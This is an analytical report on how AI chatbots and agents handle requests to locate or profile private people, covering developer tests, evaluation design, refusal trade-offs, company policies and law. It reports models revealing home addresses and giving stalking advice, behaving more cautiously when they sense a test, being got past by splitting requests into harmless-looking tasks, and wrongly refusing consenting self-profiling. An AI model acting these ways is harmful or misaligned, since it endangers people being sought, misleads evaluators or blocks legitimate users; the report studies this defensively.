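Anthropic's "tracking and surveillance" conversations are the main published example of a developer testing a model's willingness to help in this area. The company's policy experts write a description of a simulated user, including a persona, objectives and tactics. Another model (Claude Opus 4.6 in the 2026 tests) plays that user over many turns with the tested model. The score is the share of conversations in which the tested model behaved appropriately throughout, so a model that gives out an address in the tenth turn fails that conversation even if it behaved well in the first nine.

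Testing whole conversations makes sense because a requester can approach a target gradually. A stalker might begin by asking how to organize public posts and only later ask where one of the people who wrote them lives.

Anthropic substantially revised these tests for the Sonnet 5 card in June 2026 to keep up with changing threats and tactics. In one conversation, Sonnet 5 built the taxonomy the user wanted for profiling people, but declined to use it to classify social media posts. Anthropic presents this as an improvement because the model distinguished more clearly between a conceptual framework and its real-world use.

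That is a reasonable place to stop, since a taxonomy alone doesn't single anyone out. But the user still has the taxonomy, and could apply it by hand or give it to a model that refuses less often. Whether the conversation counts as a success depends on the grading rules. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, introduced a set of tests for influence operations. These tests count partial help toward a harmful outcome as harmful even if the model stops before the end, so Sonnet 5's taxonomy might well have failed.

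The new influence tests also include requests to profile dissidents and activists. Some evidence about targeting individuals therefore counts toward the influence score, and anyone who reads only the tracking and surveillance score will miss it.

### Results since June

Sonnet 5 did about as well as its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, in most categories without a system prompt (the standing instructions a product gives its model). With the system prompt used on claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer site, it matched or beat Sonnet 4.6 in every category.

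In September, Mythos 5.1 did worse on tracking and surveillance than Mythos 5 when neither had a system prompt. The claude.ai instructions helped across categories, though Anthropic said they helped most with suicide and self-harm, child safety and biology. Anthropic's reviewers also found that the model sometimes helped before it was clear what the user wanted, and sometimes relaxed a limit it had already set. Either behavior would help someone who starts with innocent questions.

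In July, Anthropic described the multi-turn behavior of Opus 5 as in line with that of the model before it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next model, Opus 5.5, reports that it regressed on influence operations and on tracking and surveillance, but improved on biological weapons. So a model can become more careful about one danger and less careful about another, and an average over all categories could hide the change.

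These results don't show how many harmful requests succeed in practice. The Mythos 5.1 tests, for example, left out the real-time detection and later monitoring that Anthropic uses with customers.

The November models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, may also notice when they are being tested. In a general audit of Mythos 5.2's behavior, Anthropic examined the model's internal activity and found signs in 43% of the transcripts that it treated the situation as a test and let that shape a choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), the company gave little or no estimate of how much this changed the model's behavior, or in which direction. That audit was separate from the surveillance conversations, but a simulated stalker could make a model suspect a test too. If a model is more careful when it suspects a test, its score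 will understate its willingness to help stalkers.

### Why the scores can't be compared

Anthropic grades each category with its own rubric. A score of 90% on surveillance and 80% on child safety wouldn't mean that a model was safer with stalkers than with child abusers, because the child safety conversations might be harder or their grading stricter.

Scores from different cards aren't comparable either, because the tests change. On single harmful requests through claude.ai, Fable 5 scored 98.51% in the June card and 99.54% in the September one. The share of failures fell by more than two-thirds, from 1.49% to 0.46%. Anthropic attributes such differences to routine updates of its evaluations.

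Comparisons within a card are safer because Anthropic generally runs the new tests on older models too. But the June card has no scores for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on the revised surveillance tests, because the company had withdrawn both models in response to a US export control directive.

Small differences may also be due to chance. The new influence tests use 16 scenarios with 10 conversations each. A score of 90% on 160 independent conversations would have a margin of error of about five points either way. The real margin is probably wider, since conversations built from the same scenario resemble one another.

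Grading one conversation at a time can also miss a requester who divides up the work. Trajectory Labs, an outside company that tested Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards, got parts of attacks by asking for them as separate defensive or educational tasks. The safeguards blocked requests that stated the objective. In four sessions the testers obtained a working attack, each time with help from a weaker model. A profiling agent like IcebergExplorer could divide its requests in the same way and produce a profile even though every conversation passed.

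### What other developers have published

OpenAI's 2023 system card for GPT-4V, an early model that could interpret images, reported that the model refused more than 98% of requests to identify people in photos. The card also warned that such a model could help locate people who didn't want to be found, but offered the reassurance that GPT-4V usually couldn't identify a location more precisely than the city. That reassurance no longer holds because newer models often can.

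In its 2024 report on Gemini 1.5, Google said the model shouldn't reveal personal information that could lead to harm. Its example was a Social Security number, which is more useful to a fraudster than to a stalker. The privacy category in Llama Guard 3, a filter Meta released the same year, covers sensitive, nonpublic information, so a profile made entirely from public posts could pass through it.

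xAI's 2025 model card for Grok 4 covered refusals of harmful requests and dangerous knowledge in fields such as biology, but it had no figure for finding someone's home. Futurism's small test of Grok provided one later that year.

These documents are one to three years old. None of them reports what it costs to find a private person, how often the model names the wrong person, or how the model compares with an ordinary web search. They show that a model usually declines to identify a person from their face, but they don't measure whether it makes a stalker's search easier.

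### Testing without exposing people

A realistic test of whether AI can find someone who is hiding would involve trying to find a real person in hiding. Researchers can avoid this in three ways.

Researchers can recruit volunteers who agree to be searched for and then check the results, which gives reliable answers about facts that appear on no public page. But people who agree probably have less to hide than people who refuse, and a woman hiding from a violent former partner shouldn't take part at all. Volunteers also can't know in advance what a search will reveal, so they need to see their results before anyone else does and be able to withdraw. Their relatives and coworkers may appear in the profiles without having agreed to anything. OpenAI used photos of its employees to represent private people in the GPT-4V tests, which is convenient, but staff may find it hard to refuse their employer.

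Researchers can also invent the target, such as a woman with a dangerous former husband, a new job and a secret address. Nobody gets hurt if the model reveals her details. This works well for measuring a model's willingness but poorly for measuring its capability, because an invented person has left no traces on the real web. Researchers can build a closed collection of pages about her, but then they decide how easy she is to find. Publishing fake pages instead could mislead other people, and her details might match those of someone real.

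The remaining option is to take public profiles and remove the identifiers, as Lermen and colleagues did with Hacker News users. This provides realistic text from hundreds of people whose identities are known, at little cost. However, those people never agreed to take part, and the method researchers develop may also work on people who are hiding.

Designs that use invented people are best for testing whether a model will help a stalker, and designs that use volunteers are best for testing whether its help makes a difference. Profiles without identifiers are useful when a test needs more targets than researchers could recruit.

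### A fuller evaluation

For biological threats, Anthropic asks people directly about uplift. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the results of an exercise in which participants worked on one of two scenarios with Mythos 5.2. In one scenario 13 of 16 participants, and in the other 14 of 16, said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model. These are estimates, and people may misjudge what they could have done alone. Mowshowitz also doubts that the method would catch a sudden jump in ability before it mattered.

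A trial of how much AI agents help people find someone could include a comparison group and would not need a laboratory. Researchers would recruit novices and randomly assign them to search with or without an AI agent. Both groups should have access to search engines and data brokers, because people who ask an AI to find someone already do. Otherwise, researchers would credit the AI with finding addresses that anyone could buy.

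The targets would be consenting adults who vary in how much information about them is online, including some who have removed their data broker listings. When the task is to name the owner of an anonymous account, some accounts should belong to people whom nobody could identify from public pages, because leaving them out inflates precision.

Participants would work in supervised sessions and contact nobody. Volunteers could choose a former address as the correct answer, so no stranger learns where they live now. A wrong answer may point to someone who never consented to the study, so researchers should record the error and delete the name.

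For each search, evaluators would record whether the answer was right, wrong or missing, along with the time and cost. They would then repeat the trial with a version of the model that has no safeguards, as Anthropic does in its weapons tests, to separate what the model can do from what it does with safeguards in place.

The evaluation also needs pairs of requests that ask for the same thing in different circumstances, sent separately and about invented people. For example, a man who has been threatening his former wife and a court officer who has to deliver papers to her might both ask for her address. Overall refusal rates can't replace these pairs. Fable 5.1 refused only 0.34% of harmless requests on claude.ai, but that figure combines 16 policy areas, so people with good reasons to look for someone could still be refused often.

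### Reading an invented result

The figures below are invented. Novices tried to find a volunteer's home address, starting from the person's name and employer. The costs include the novices' time at $20 an hour.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Searches | 200 | 200 |
| Right address | 60 | 90 |
| Wrong address | 10 | 40 |
| No answer | 130 | 70 |
| Average time per search | 60 min | 12 min |
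| Average cost per search | $21 | $6 |
| Right address in the 50 searches for people who had removed their broker listings | 2 | 12 |
| Harmful requests refused | – | 70 of 100 |
| Matched legitimate requests refused | – | 40 of 100 |

Recall rose from 30% to 45%, an uplift of 15 percentage points. With 200 searches in each group, the true difference could plausibly be from about 6 to 24 points. The range would be wider if each novice did several of those searches, because one person's skill would affect several results.

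Precision was 69% in the AI group (90 of 130 answers), compared with 86% in the other group (60 of 70). The AI group found 50% more correct addresses, but it also gave four times as many wrong ones (40 compared with 10). A report that gave only recall would leave out the 40 households that a stalker could have been sent to by mistake.

The difference in effort is much larger than the difference in recall. Without AI, the novices spent 200 hours to find 60 people, or 3 hours and 20 minutes per correct address. With AI, they spent 40 hours to find 90, or about 27 minutes each. The cost per correct address fell from $70 to about $13. A man looking for one woman would gladly spend the three hours, so the 15-point difference in recall matters most in his case. Someone working through a list of officials cares about the number of correct addresses per hour, which was 7.5 times as high with AI.

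The people who had removed their broker listings lost the most protection. The novices found them in 4% of searches without AI and 24% with it, while the rate in the other 150 searches rose from 39% to 52%. This would be the most worrying result in the table, but it is based on only 14 successful searches, so researchers should repeat the test with more people before relying on it.

The refusals show that the system can tell the two kinds of request apart to some extent. If it had refused 70 of the legitimate requests too, it would have been reacting to the subject and not the circumstances. But it still helped with 30 of the 100 harmful requests at the first attempt and refused 40 legitimate ones.

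The table can't show how many people outside the trial would attempt such a search. Developers can best find this out because they have the logs. For cybersecurity, Anthropic has sampled real requests flagged by its monitoring and had a language model grade them, using a method meant to preserve users' privacy. A company could count requests for a private person's whereabouts in the same way and report how many its model answered. Researchers would have to ask the targets what happened to them. Surveys of stalking victims could include a question about how the offender found them, although many victims won't know.

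## When an AI system should refuse to find or profile someone

A man gives a chatbot a woman's full name and asks where she lives now. He may be a stalker, a process server with court papers to deliver, or an adoptee who has just learned his birth mother's name. A woman who asks the same question about a man may have left him after years of abuse and want to know whether he has moved near her. The wording can be identical in all four cases, and the person being sought isn't there to object.

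Because the target isn't part of the conversation, a company is also more likely to hear about mistaken refusals than mistaken disclosures. A process server who gets a refusal can complain the same day, while a woman whose address the chatbot gave away may never learn where her stalker got it.

### What assistants do with such requests

In Futurism's December 2025 test, Grok gave current home addresses for 10 of 33 private people and outdated ones for another seven, according to Harrison Dupré in *Elon Musk's Grok AI Is Doxxing Home Addresses of Everyday People*. In about a dozen cases it returned details of other people, often a list of those with similar names, so it pointed to a wrong or doubtful address more often than to the right one. It also gave phone numbers, email addresses and relatives' addresses that nobody had requested, and it flatly refused only once.

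In a follow-up the same week, Harrison Dupré reported that Grok also gave detailed advice in response to questions that were openly about stalking.

ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude declined Futurism's similar requests for addresses. In January 2026, Sherman asked those three and Meta AI whether they could provide "someone's" address, without naming anyone, and they also declined. He then asked Gemini and ChatGPT where else he might find an address, and both explained which public records and commercial services to try. Gemini named specific people-search sites immediately, while ChatGPT named them only when he asked again.

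He could have found much the same directions with a search engine, as Sherman acknowledges. They matter most to someone who doesn't know that data brokers exist. For everyone else, the first refusal only meant asking one more question.

In October 2026, *AI chatbots are falling prey to manipulative prompts that could help stalkers* (Mehrotra, 2026) covered a study that was mainly about the advice chatbots give to victims. NYU Tandon's own announcement of the study, *AI Chatbots Often Give Unsafe or Incomplete Advice to Survivors*, has the more accurate headline.

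*Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and two chatbots built for abuse survivors, Ruth and Aimee. The questions came from public forums and research papers, and some looked as if an abuser had written them. All four systems could help perpetrators, and the two survivor chatbots answered two-thirds of these questions. But the researchers graded those two on only about six such questions, so "two-thirds" probably means four. This shows that a chatbot built for survivors can help an abuser, but the sample is too small to give a reliable estimate of how often.

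In a much larger test of a related kind of request, Lyu, Estradé Albiol and Vergés Bosch (2026, *The Domestic Unprotected Zone*) asked six chatbots to write messages in which an abuser justifies acts such as tracking or threatening a woman. Each chatbot received 1,600 requests in December 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 96.6% of them and ChatGPT 5.2 refused 91.1%, while systems from Google, Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family each refused fewer than 1%. Google's Gemini had declined to give out addresses that same month, so a system that refuses to help find a woman may still write messages justifying her abuse.

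When the researchers added a preamble about European law on violence against women, all six systems refused nearly everything. The lax ones were evidently able to refuse. But every request in the test was harmful, so the result doesn't show how many acceptable requests the preamble would block.

### What the companies' rules cover

Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, in force since November 12, 2026, has the most detailed rules. It bans identifying, unmasking or locating people from anonymous activity, and compiling dossiers on them, "in order to harass, intimidate, surveil, or cause harm to the target". It separately bans tracking people without their consent, with exceptions for journalism and for analysis that people have agreed to. Anthropic's older *Updating our usage policy* described a ban on gathering information about someone to "track, target, or report on their identity", which, read literally,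 would have applied to many reporters.

Anthropic is stricter about agents. Its *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* prohibits using them to profile people based on sensitive characteristics or "personal circumstances", whatever the purpose, and to search facial recognition websites.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, prohibit users from acting to "aggregate, monitor, profile, or distribute" people's private or sensitive information without their authorization. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* bars tracking or monitoring people without their consent, and using personal data without legally required consent. According to ConductAtlas, a site that analyzes companies' terms, Google can allow exceptions, for example where a substantial public benefit outweighs the harm.

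xAI's rules now carry the company name SpaceXSI. SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) bans "stalking, doxing, or phishing" and violations of privacy, without spelling out what this means for locating or profiling someone. xAI's terms already prohibited violating a person's privacy when Grok was giving out home addresses, so the rule alone changed little.

Meta's defense of the questions it suggested about Kalie Robins's daughters implies that an AI system may search for anything the requester can already see.

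| Company | What decides whether a search is allowed | Difficulty when a stranger asks for an address |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Mainly the requester's purpose, or the target's consent to tracking | The model can't see the purpose |
| OpenAI | The target's authorization | An adoptee or process server won't have it |
| Google | Consent to tracking, and legal requirements | A single lookup may not count as tracking |
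| SpaceXSI | Whether the act is stalking, doxxing or a breach of privacy | The act may come after the answer |

A rule based on purpose correctly allows an adoptee's search and forbids a stalker's, but the model has to guess which of them is asking. A rule based on the target's permission removes the need to guess, but it forbids both searches. It also leaves open whether an address that a broker already sells counts as "private". These documents mainly tell customers what they may do, whereas a model that has to answer within seconds needs a rule it can apply without knowing who is asking.

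### If one requester in a hundred means harm

If one in every hundred people who ask for someone's details means harm, a system that refuses them all inconveniences 99 people with acceptable reasons and may stop the one who means harm. Refusing makes sense only when the harm it prevents outweighs those 99 inconveniences.

The comparison has four parts. Let *p* be the share of requesters who mean harm, *H* the average harm if one of them gets an answer, *s* the share of them whom a refusal really stops, and *C* the average cost of a refusal to everyone else. Refusing is better than answering when

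*p* × *s* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*.

At one in a hundred, *s* × *H* has to be more than 99 times *C*.

The numbers below are invented. The unit of harm is one ordinary inconvenience, such as an hour spent finding the answer another way, so *C* is 1. *H* is an average that includes people who mean harm but never act.

| Request | Harm if answered (*H*) | Share stopped (*s*) | Harm prevented | Cost to the other 99 | Better choice |
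|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A private person's home address | 10,000 | 10% | 1,000 | 99 | Refuse |
| A work email on an employer's website | 200 | 5% | 10 | 99 | Answer |
| A public official's office address | 200 | 5% | 10 | 99 | Answer |
| A public official's home address | 20,000 | 10% | 2,000 | 99 | Refuse |

For a private home address, the benefits of refusing outweigh the drawbacks by about ten to one, even though refusing stops only a tenth of the people who mean harm. The drawbacks would outweigh the benefits if that share, *s*, fell below about 1%, as it would if nearly everyone refused bought the address from a broker instead. The case for refusing is therefore strongest for people whom no broker lists, such as a woman who has moved to escape someone and removed her records. But a system shouldn't search first and refuse only if it finds the address, because refusing would then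 reveal that the address can be found.

Some of the 99 lose more than an hour. If one is a survivor for whom the answer is worth 500 units, the total loss rises from 99 to 598. That is still less than the 1,000 I invented for the harm, but someone who put the harm at 500 would reach the opposite conclusion.

An AI system should help people find a work email that an employer has published so that strangers can write to the employee. Refusing would burden students, customers and job applicants to withhold something anyone can read where the employer posted it. The system should refuse if the employer has taken the address down after threats.

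For an official, the answer depends on which fact the requester wants. Holding public office is a reason for a system to say more about someone's work, but not about where she lives. Voters have good reasons to ask how a legislator voted or whom she met, and refusing to answer harms the public as well as the requester. Withholding her home address does very little harm, because her office address meets almost every legitimate need to reach her. Melissa Hortman's murder shows how high *H* can be.

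The requester's other remarks can change *p*. Suppose 30% of those who mean harm mention that the target has stopped answering them, and only 1% of the others do. Then about 23% of the people who mention it mean harm, so refusing them all burdens roughly three people who mean no harm for each one who does. A careful stalker will leave that detail out, but a system that ignores it, as Grok ignored much plainer signs, gives up an easy way to stop the careless ones.

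The comparison so far is between a full answer and a flat refusal. A partial answer may inconvenience fewer honest requesters than a refusal would, without helping dishonest ones much. For example, if an office phone number satisfies 70 of the 99 honest requesters, only 29 are still inconvenienced.

### Five hard cases

Each request in the following table has a good reason behind it, and each could come from somebody with a bad one.

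| Requester | What they want to know | Who else might ask |
|---|---|---|
| A process server | Where a man who is dodging a lawsuit lives | A lender who plans to threaten him |
| An adoptee | How to reach his birth mother | A man obsessed with her who claims to be her son |
| An abuse survivor | Whether her former husband has moved nearby | An abuser looking for the wife who left him |
| A woman with a first date | Whether the man is who he says he is | His jealous former partner |
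| A reporter | Whether a mayor secretly runs an anonymous account | A mayor trying to unmask a critic |

#### A narrower answer

The woman with a date can get most of what she needs without his address. The system could confirm that a man with that name works at the hospital he mentioned, and leave out his street, relatives and phone number. His former partner would learn little she didn't already know from this reply. The reply should also include how likely the match is to be correct, since another man may share his name.

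The reporter could ask the system to compare the account with the mayor's public statements instead of asking it who owns the account. That keeps private citizens out of the results and avoids accusing one of them by mistake. It protects them only if the system limits such comparisons to people in public roles, because an employer could otherwise check an account against each of its employees in turn.

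The survivor might need only a yes or no answer about whether her abuser lives within 20 miles of her. But each well-chosen yes-or-no question can halve the area in which someone might live, so around 17 questions can narrow a county of 1,000 square miles to a single block of about a hundredth of a square mile. An abuser could ask all 17 in a few minutes, so this kind of answer is safe only if the system also limits how often anyone can ask for it.

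Nothing narrower than an address helps the process server.

#### Asking the purpose

When Sherman asked ChatGPT for an address, it invited him to explain his goal. All five requesters in the table could give a good explanation, but so could people pretending to be them.

Some evidence suggests that a good story persuades AI systems too easily. Prakash and colleagues' standard prompt for GPT-4o introduced every question as coming from a victim of abuse, even questions that looked like an abuser's. GPT-4o did not reliably refuse when the question contradicted that claim.

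Mentioning a relationship can also make a system more likely to comply when it should make the system more cautious. Lyu and colleagues sent ChatGPT and Claude 300 pairs of harmful requests that differed only in whether the woman was the writer's partner or someone he hardly knew. When she was his partner, ChatGPT complied 4.4 times as often and Claude 10.8 times as often. The researchers had chosen many cases in which the systems were already prone to comply, so the ratios may not hold for ordinary use. The direction of the effect is still worrying, because a man who says he is looking for his wife may be the person she is hiding from.

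Asking why a user wants the information is still worthwhile, as long as a plausible answer isn't automatically enough to get it. An adoptee who explains why he is searching can get different help than a process server would. Some people will admit that they want to frighten someone. A false explanation also leaves a record that may matter later, though only after the harm is done.

#### Verified professional access

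Process servers are the best candidates for special access because they can document their employer, their license where one is required, and a court case that names the person they are looking for. AI companies already make similar arrangements for other risks. Anthropic lets people in cybersecurity and the life sciences apply for adjusted safeguards, and OpenAI grants approved partners exceptions to some of its rules.

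A credential shows who someone is but not why they are searching. US prosecutors accused two Twitter employees of spying for Saudi Arabia, and both had real jobs there. A program for finding people should therefore approve each search, tie it to a case number, and let an auditor check afterward that the case exists.

Reporters are harder to verify. Many are freelancers, and a government can issue press cards to its own agents. The survivor has no professional credentials to show, but a trained advocate could make the request for her. Using an advocate might also be better because Prakash and colleagues rated 86% of the chatbots' answers to survivors' questions as inaccurate, incomplete or unsafe.

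People who want to check their own exposure should be the easiest group to verify, but AI systems refuse them too. Lin, Pi and colleagues, in *Consent-Based LLM-OSINT for Person Profile Compilation*, found that Claude and ChatGPT's Deep Research often declined to profile people, although the study's only targets were team members who had consented. The team then built its own system, which produced surprisingly rich profiles. The refusals blocked an acceptable use and would not have stopped anyone else who could write software. An AI system could let people prove their identity by logging in to one of their public accounts, and then help them.

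#### A message to the target

Only one of these alternatives gives the target a say. The system, or an organization working with it, would find the birth mother privately and pass on one message from the adoptee. Unless she replied, he would learn nothing, not even whether the search had succeeded. ChatGPT came close to this when it offered to help Sherman write a polite message asking for someone's contact details, but he would have needed a way to send it.

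A service that relays messages without revealing the recipient's contact details also gives a stalker a way to reach someone who has cut him off. The service would have to screen messages for threats, allow only one, and let the recipient block further contact. Even a kind letter from a child she gave up for adoption can harm a woman if her husband opens it and has never heard of the child.

The same response would ruin the process server's work, because the man would know that someone was coming. It could endanger the survivor, because a system that contacted her abuser on her behalf would alert him. Prakash and colleagues found that failing to warn against alerting the abuser while collecting evidence was one of the most common faults in chatbots' advice, occurring 88 times.

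#### Limits on repeated searches

A limit on the number of searches about any one private individual would hinder a stalker more than a limit on searches overall, which would mainly inconvenience a process server. A stalker looks up the same person repeatedly. A process server may look up hundreds of people, but usually each of them for one case, and a woman who has a date with a man needs to look him up only once.

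The survivor is the exception again, because she may want to check every month whether her former husband has moved. A limit of one yes-or-no answer a month would allow this, while an abuser who needed 17 answers would have to wait well over a year. The limit works only if opening a new account doesn't reset the count.

### Tasks spread over many requests

Refusals are usually based on a single request, or at most one conversation. A requester can avoid them by dividing the work into small clerical tasks, as the profiling agent IcebergExplorer did. In this system, built by Lin and colleagues, a planning program chooses a batch of searches, reviews the results, and repeats until it has enough. Other steps merge duplicate names and settle contradictions, and a separate stage writes the report.

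A model that considers only one step at a time can miss much of the evidence that a user means harm. Suppose again that one user in a hundred is looking for someone to hurt, and that such a user is twice as likely as anyone else to ask a certain kind of small question, such as which gym a woman mentions in her posts. After one question, the chance that the user means harm is 2%, which hardly justifies a refusal. If the questions are independent, each one about the same woman doubles the odds, which started at 1 to 99. After seven questions the odds are 128 to 99, or a 56% chance, but a model that judges each question separately would still estimate 2%.

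Real questions aren't independent, since anyone who asks one thing about a woman is likely to ask another, so the true figure would rise more slowly. But the system can't add up the evidence unless it remembers earlier requests, and Lyu and colleagues showed that a system can lose that memory when a new conversation starts. When they told ChatGPT and Claude that an answer had been harmful, the systems agreed every time. The researchers then sent the same requests in new sessions, on the same day and a week later, and between 96% and 100% got through again.

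Companies can look for patterns outside the model. According to a help page on its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, Google uses automated systems and human reviewers to detect behavior that suggests misuse, including privacy violations. Anthropic can slow down, limit or suspend an account. These measures suit a task spread over many requests better than refusal does, but they may take effect only after the requester has the person's address.

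Counting searches by account also misses a stalker who opens several accounts. To catch him, a company would have to count searches by target, which means keeping a record of who is looking for whom. That record would be useful to a stalker, a blackmailer or a government, and it would expose the survivor along with everyone else. A company could reduce the danger by storing a scrambled code in place of each name and deleting it after a few weeks. Common names would still set off false alarms, because twenty people asking about twenty different women called Maria Garcia would look like a campaign against one woman.

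No company can count the requests that go to its competitors. If the user in the example sends four of the seven questions to one chatbot and three to another, the first company's estimate reaches only 14% and the second's only 7%. If he runs a model on his own computer, nobody counts his requests.

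## What the law gives the person targeted

If a chatbot gives a woman's address to her stalker, she could try to hold three parties responsible: the stalker, the company that runs the chatbot, and the data broker or website that supplied the address. Different laws apply to each, and most help her only after the stalker has found her.

### The man who asked

Looking up where someone lives is legal in most places. The US federal stalking statute applies when someone uses the internet to engage in a "course of conduct" with intent to kill, injure, harass or intimidate another person. That conduct must include at least two acts, and it must either put the target in reasonable fear of death or serious injury or be conduct that could be expected to cause substantial emotional distress. A question to a chatbot could count as one of those acts, but a single question isn't a crime under this statute,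 even if the person asking plans to use the answer against the target.

Prosecutors also have to prove the defendant's state of mind. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the US Supreme Court threw out the stalking conviction of a man who had sent a singer hundreds of Facebook messages, because the state had shown only that a reasonable person would find them threatening. In cases that rest on threats, prosecutors must now show that the sender at least consciously disregarded the risk of frightening the target. Chatbot logs may make this easier, since people sometimes tell a chatbot plans they would hide from everyone else.

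Doxxing laws usually require that someone release the information. California's law, for example, doesn't cover a stalker who finds a person's address and keeps it to himself. Under that law, it is a misdemeanor to distribute a person's details electronically, without consent, in order to put them in fear and cause imminent harassment or injury by others.

A judge can issue a restraining order before any violence occurs, but usually needs evidence of past threats or abuse. The target also has to know who is looking for her.

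Intent is even harder to prove when an agent acts without orders. If the operator of the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh really didn't know about the post, a harassment charge would probably fail. Defamation law fits better, because a private person suing over a false statement generally has to prove carelessness, not intent.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers collecting information about people as well as publishing it, but exempts anything an individual does in "a purely personal or household activity". Without that exemption, people would need a legal basis for keeping an address book, but it may also cover a private individual's search for information about someone else.

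The EU's Court of Justice reads the household exemption narrowly. It refused the exemption in 2003 to a Swedish church volunteer who had written about her colleagues on a public web page, and in 2014 to a Czech homeowner whose security camera also filmed a public footpath. Someone who posts a dossier online would therefore lose the exemption. Someone who compiles one and shows it to nobody has a better claim, although the target could cite the camera case to argue that the compiler was also watching a person outside his own household.

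### A firm that sold an address

The closest American precedent for suing a provider is *Helen Remsburg, Administratrix Of The Estate Of Amy Lynn Boyer V. Docusearch* (Dalianis, 2003), a New Hampshire Supreme Court case that arose from Boyer's murder. In July 1999 the man who later killed her paid Docusearch, an online investigation firm, $20 for her date of birth. The firm sent him birth dates for several women with the same name, but not hers. Over the next six weeks he bought her Social Security number, home address and work address. A subcontractor had obtained the work address by phoning her and lying about who was calling.

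He paid $204 in total, after a refund for one failed search. Five weeks after the last delivery, he drove to her workplace, shot her dead as she left, and killed himself.

The woman's estate sued Docusearch in federal court, which asked the New Hampshire Supreme Court what state law required. Private citizens generally have no duty to protect others from crime, but there is an exception when a defendant's own conduct creates "an especial temptation and opportunity for criminal misconduct". Because stalkers were known to use investigators and identity thieves were known to use Social Security numbers, the court held that the risk was foreseeable enough that an investigator owes a duty of reasonable care to the person whose information it discloses. The court said this was especially true when the investigator does not know the client or the client's purpose.

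The court decided that Docusearch owed the woman a duty. It did not decide whether the firm had breached that duty or was liable.

Privacy law gave the estate much less. A claim for intrusion requires something secret or private, and the court held that a work address isn't private when the public can readily see where someone works. The Social Security number might support an intrusion claim, and the deceptive phone call could support a claim under the state's consumer protection law. The duty of care didn't depend on secrecy, so the common defense that a fact was already public can defeat a claim for invasion of privacy without defeating one for negligence.

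### Whether that duty reaches a chatbot

Much of the reasoning in the Docusearch case also applies to a chatbot that looks up a private person's home address. Chatbot companies could hardly argue that stalking was unforeseeable when their own usage rules forbid it. Like Docusearch, they usually don't know why someone is asking. Sometimes they have more warning than Docusearch did, as when Grok answered questions that were openly about stalking.

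The duty might also protect people whom a chatbot confuses with the target. Docusearch's first answer gave a future murderer the birth dates of several other women, and Grok gave out the details of people with similar names. If such an answer leads an angry man to the wrong house, the disclosure has foreseeably endangered the people living there too.

A chatbot company would still have several defenses. The ruling binds only New Hampshire's courts, and the New Hampshire Supreme Court (2014) later listed it among the "limited circumstances" in which someone has a duty to protect others from criminals. It also concerned investigators who sell information to clients, and Docusearch's staff had six weeks to question why one man kept buying information about one woman. A chatbot may answer in seconds, free of charge, with no employee involved. Automation seems a poor excuse, since the company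 chose to let software answer such questions, but it makes reasonable care harder to define.

Causation may be harder to prove than duty. If the chatbot repeated a broker's listing, the company could argue that the stalker would have found the address anyway. A target would have a better case if an agent had worked out her address from scattered posts, because the stalker would have had no listing to find.

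The company would probably also invoke Section 230, the federal law that stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of content someone else provided. The company's claim to that protection is stronger when the chatbot quotes a broker's page than when it draws its own conclusion from several pages, so the target has another advantage when the answer is an inference.

The reasoning weakens when an answer reveals less about where one person is. Telling someone that county offices keep property records adds little risk for any particular person. Working out where a street photo was taken is harder to classify, because the company may not know that a target is in the photo or lives nearby. A court could extend the New Hampshire duty to home-address lookups without making companies liable for every answer that a criminal finds useful.

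### European rules for the provider

The GDPR's household exemption covers people's personal activities, but the preamble says the law still applies to businesses that provide the means for them. So even if a stalker's own search is exempt, the chatbot company has obligations toward the woman he is looking for.

How many obligations a company has depends on its role. A "controller", which decides why and how to use personal data, has most of them, while a "processor" handles data on a controller's instructions. With a chatbot, the user chooses the target, but the company chooses which sources to search and how to combine them. If the company could successfully claim to be only the user's processor, and the user were exempt, nobody would have a controller's full obligations.

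A 2014 ruling against Google makes that argument difficult. The Court of Justice held that a search engine is the controller of its own search results. It said that the results of searching for a person's name give a "structured overview" of that person, made of facts that would otherwise have been very hard to connect. The court therefore allowed people to ask Google to remove certain results for their name even when the original pages lawfully stay up. The reasoning resembles the US Supreme Court's in the rap sheet case, but here it gave the person a right against a private company. A chatbot that searches the web for a name and writes a profile connects the facts more thoroughly than a list of links does.

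The GDPR also covers inferences. It defines personal data as any information relating to an identifiable person, and in 2017 the Court of Justice held that this includes opinions and assessments. If a system guesses someone's income from restaurant reviews, the guess is personal data even if it is wrong. Some inferences get extra protection because they reveal special-category data, such as health, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation, which companies may use only under narrow exceptions. In 2022 the court held that publishing the name of someone's partner could indirectly reveal sexual orientation.

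A home address remains personal data even when it appears in a public register, but it isn't in one of the special categories that get stronger protection. A company can use it if its legitimate interests outweigh the person's. That balance should favor a woman in hiding, but the company may not know that she is hiding until she objects. The special categories don't track physical danger very well, since they include how she voted but not her address.

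People can demand a copy of their data, have errors corrected, and ask for erasure, but they first have to know which company to ask. These rights work best against stored records. When a chatbot compiles an answer for one user, the only stored copy may be in that user's chat history. A person who learns that a chatbot falsely linked her to an anonymous account can ask the company to fix the error, but the next user may get the same mistake from a fresh search.

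Enforcement can also be slow or incomplete. In 2024 the Dutch regulator fined Clearview AI €30.5 million. The American firm, which had collected billions of face photos from the web, had no office in the EU and called the decision unenforceable.

### Two bans in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act goes further and bans some practices outright, including, since February 2025, AI systems that build or expand facial recognition databases through "untargeted scraping" of face images from the internet or security cameras. The ban protects individuals mainly by making it harder to build databases that include everyone, and it could stop a company from creating the kind that the Harvard students used for their camera glasses. But it doesn't ban searching for one chosen person, because that search is targeted. It also may not apply if Meta fills a database with its own users' profile pictures, since that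 isn't scraping the internet, although the GDPR treats face recognition data as a special category.

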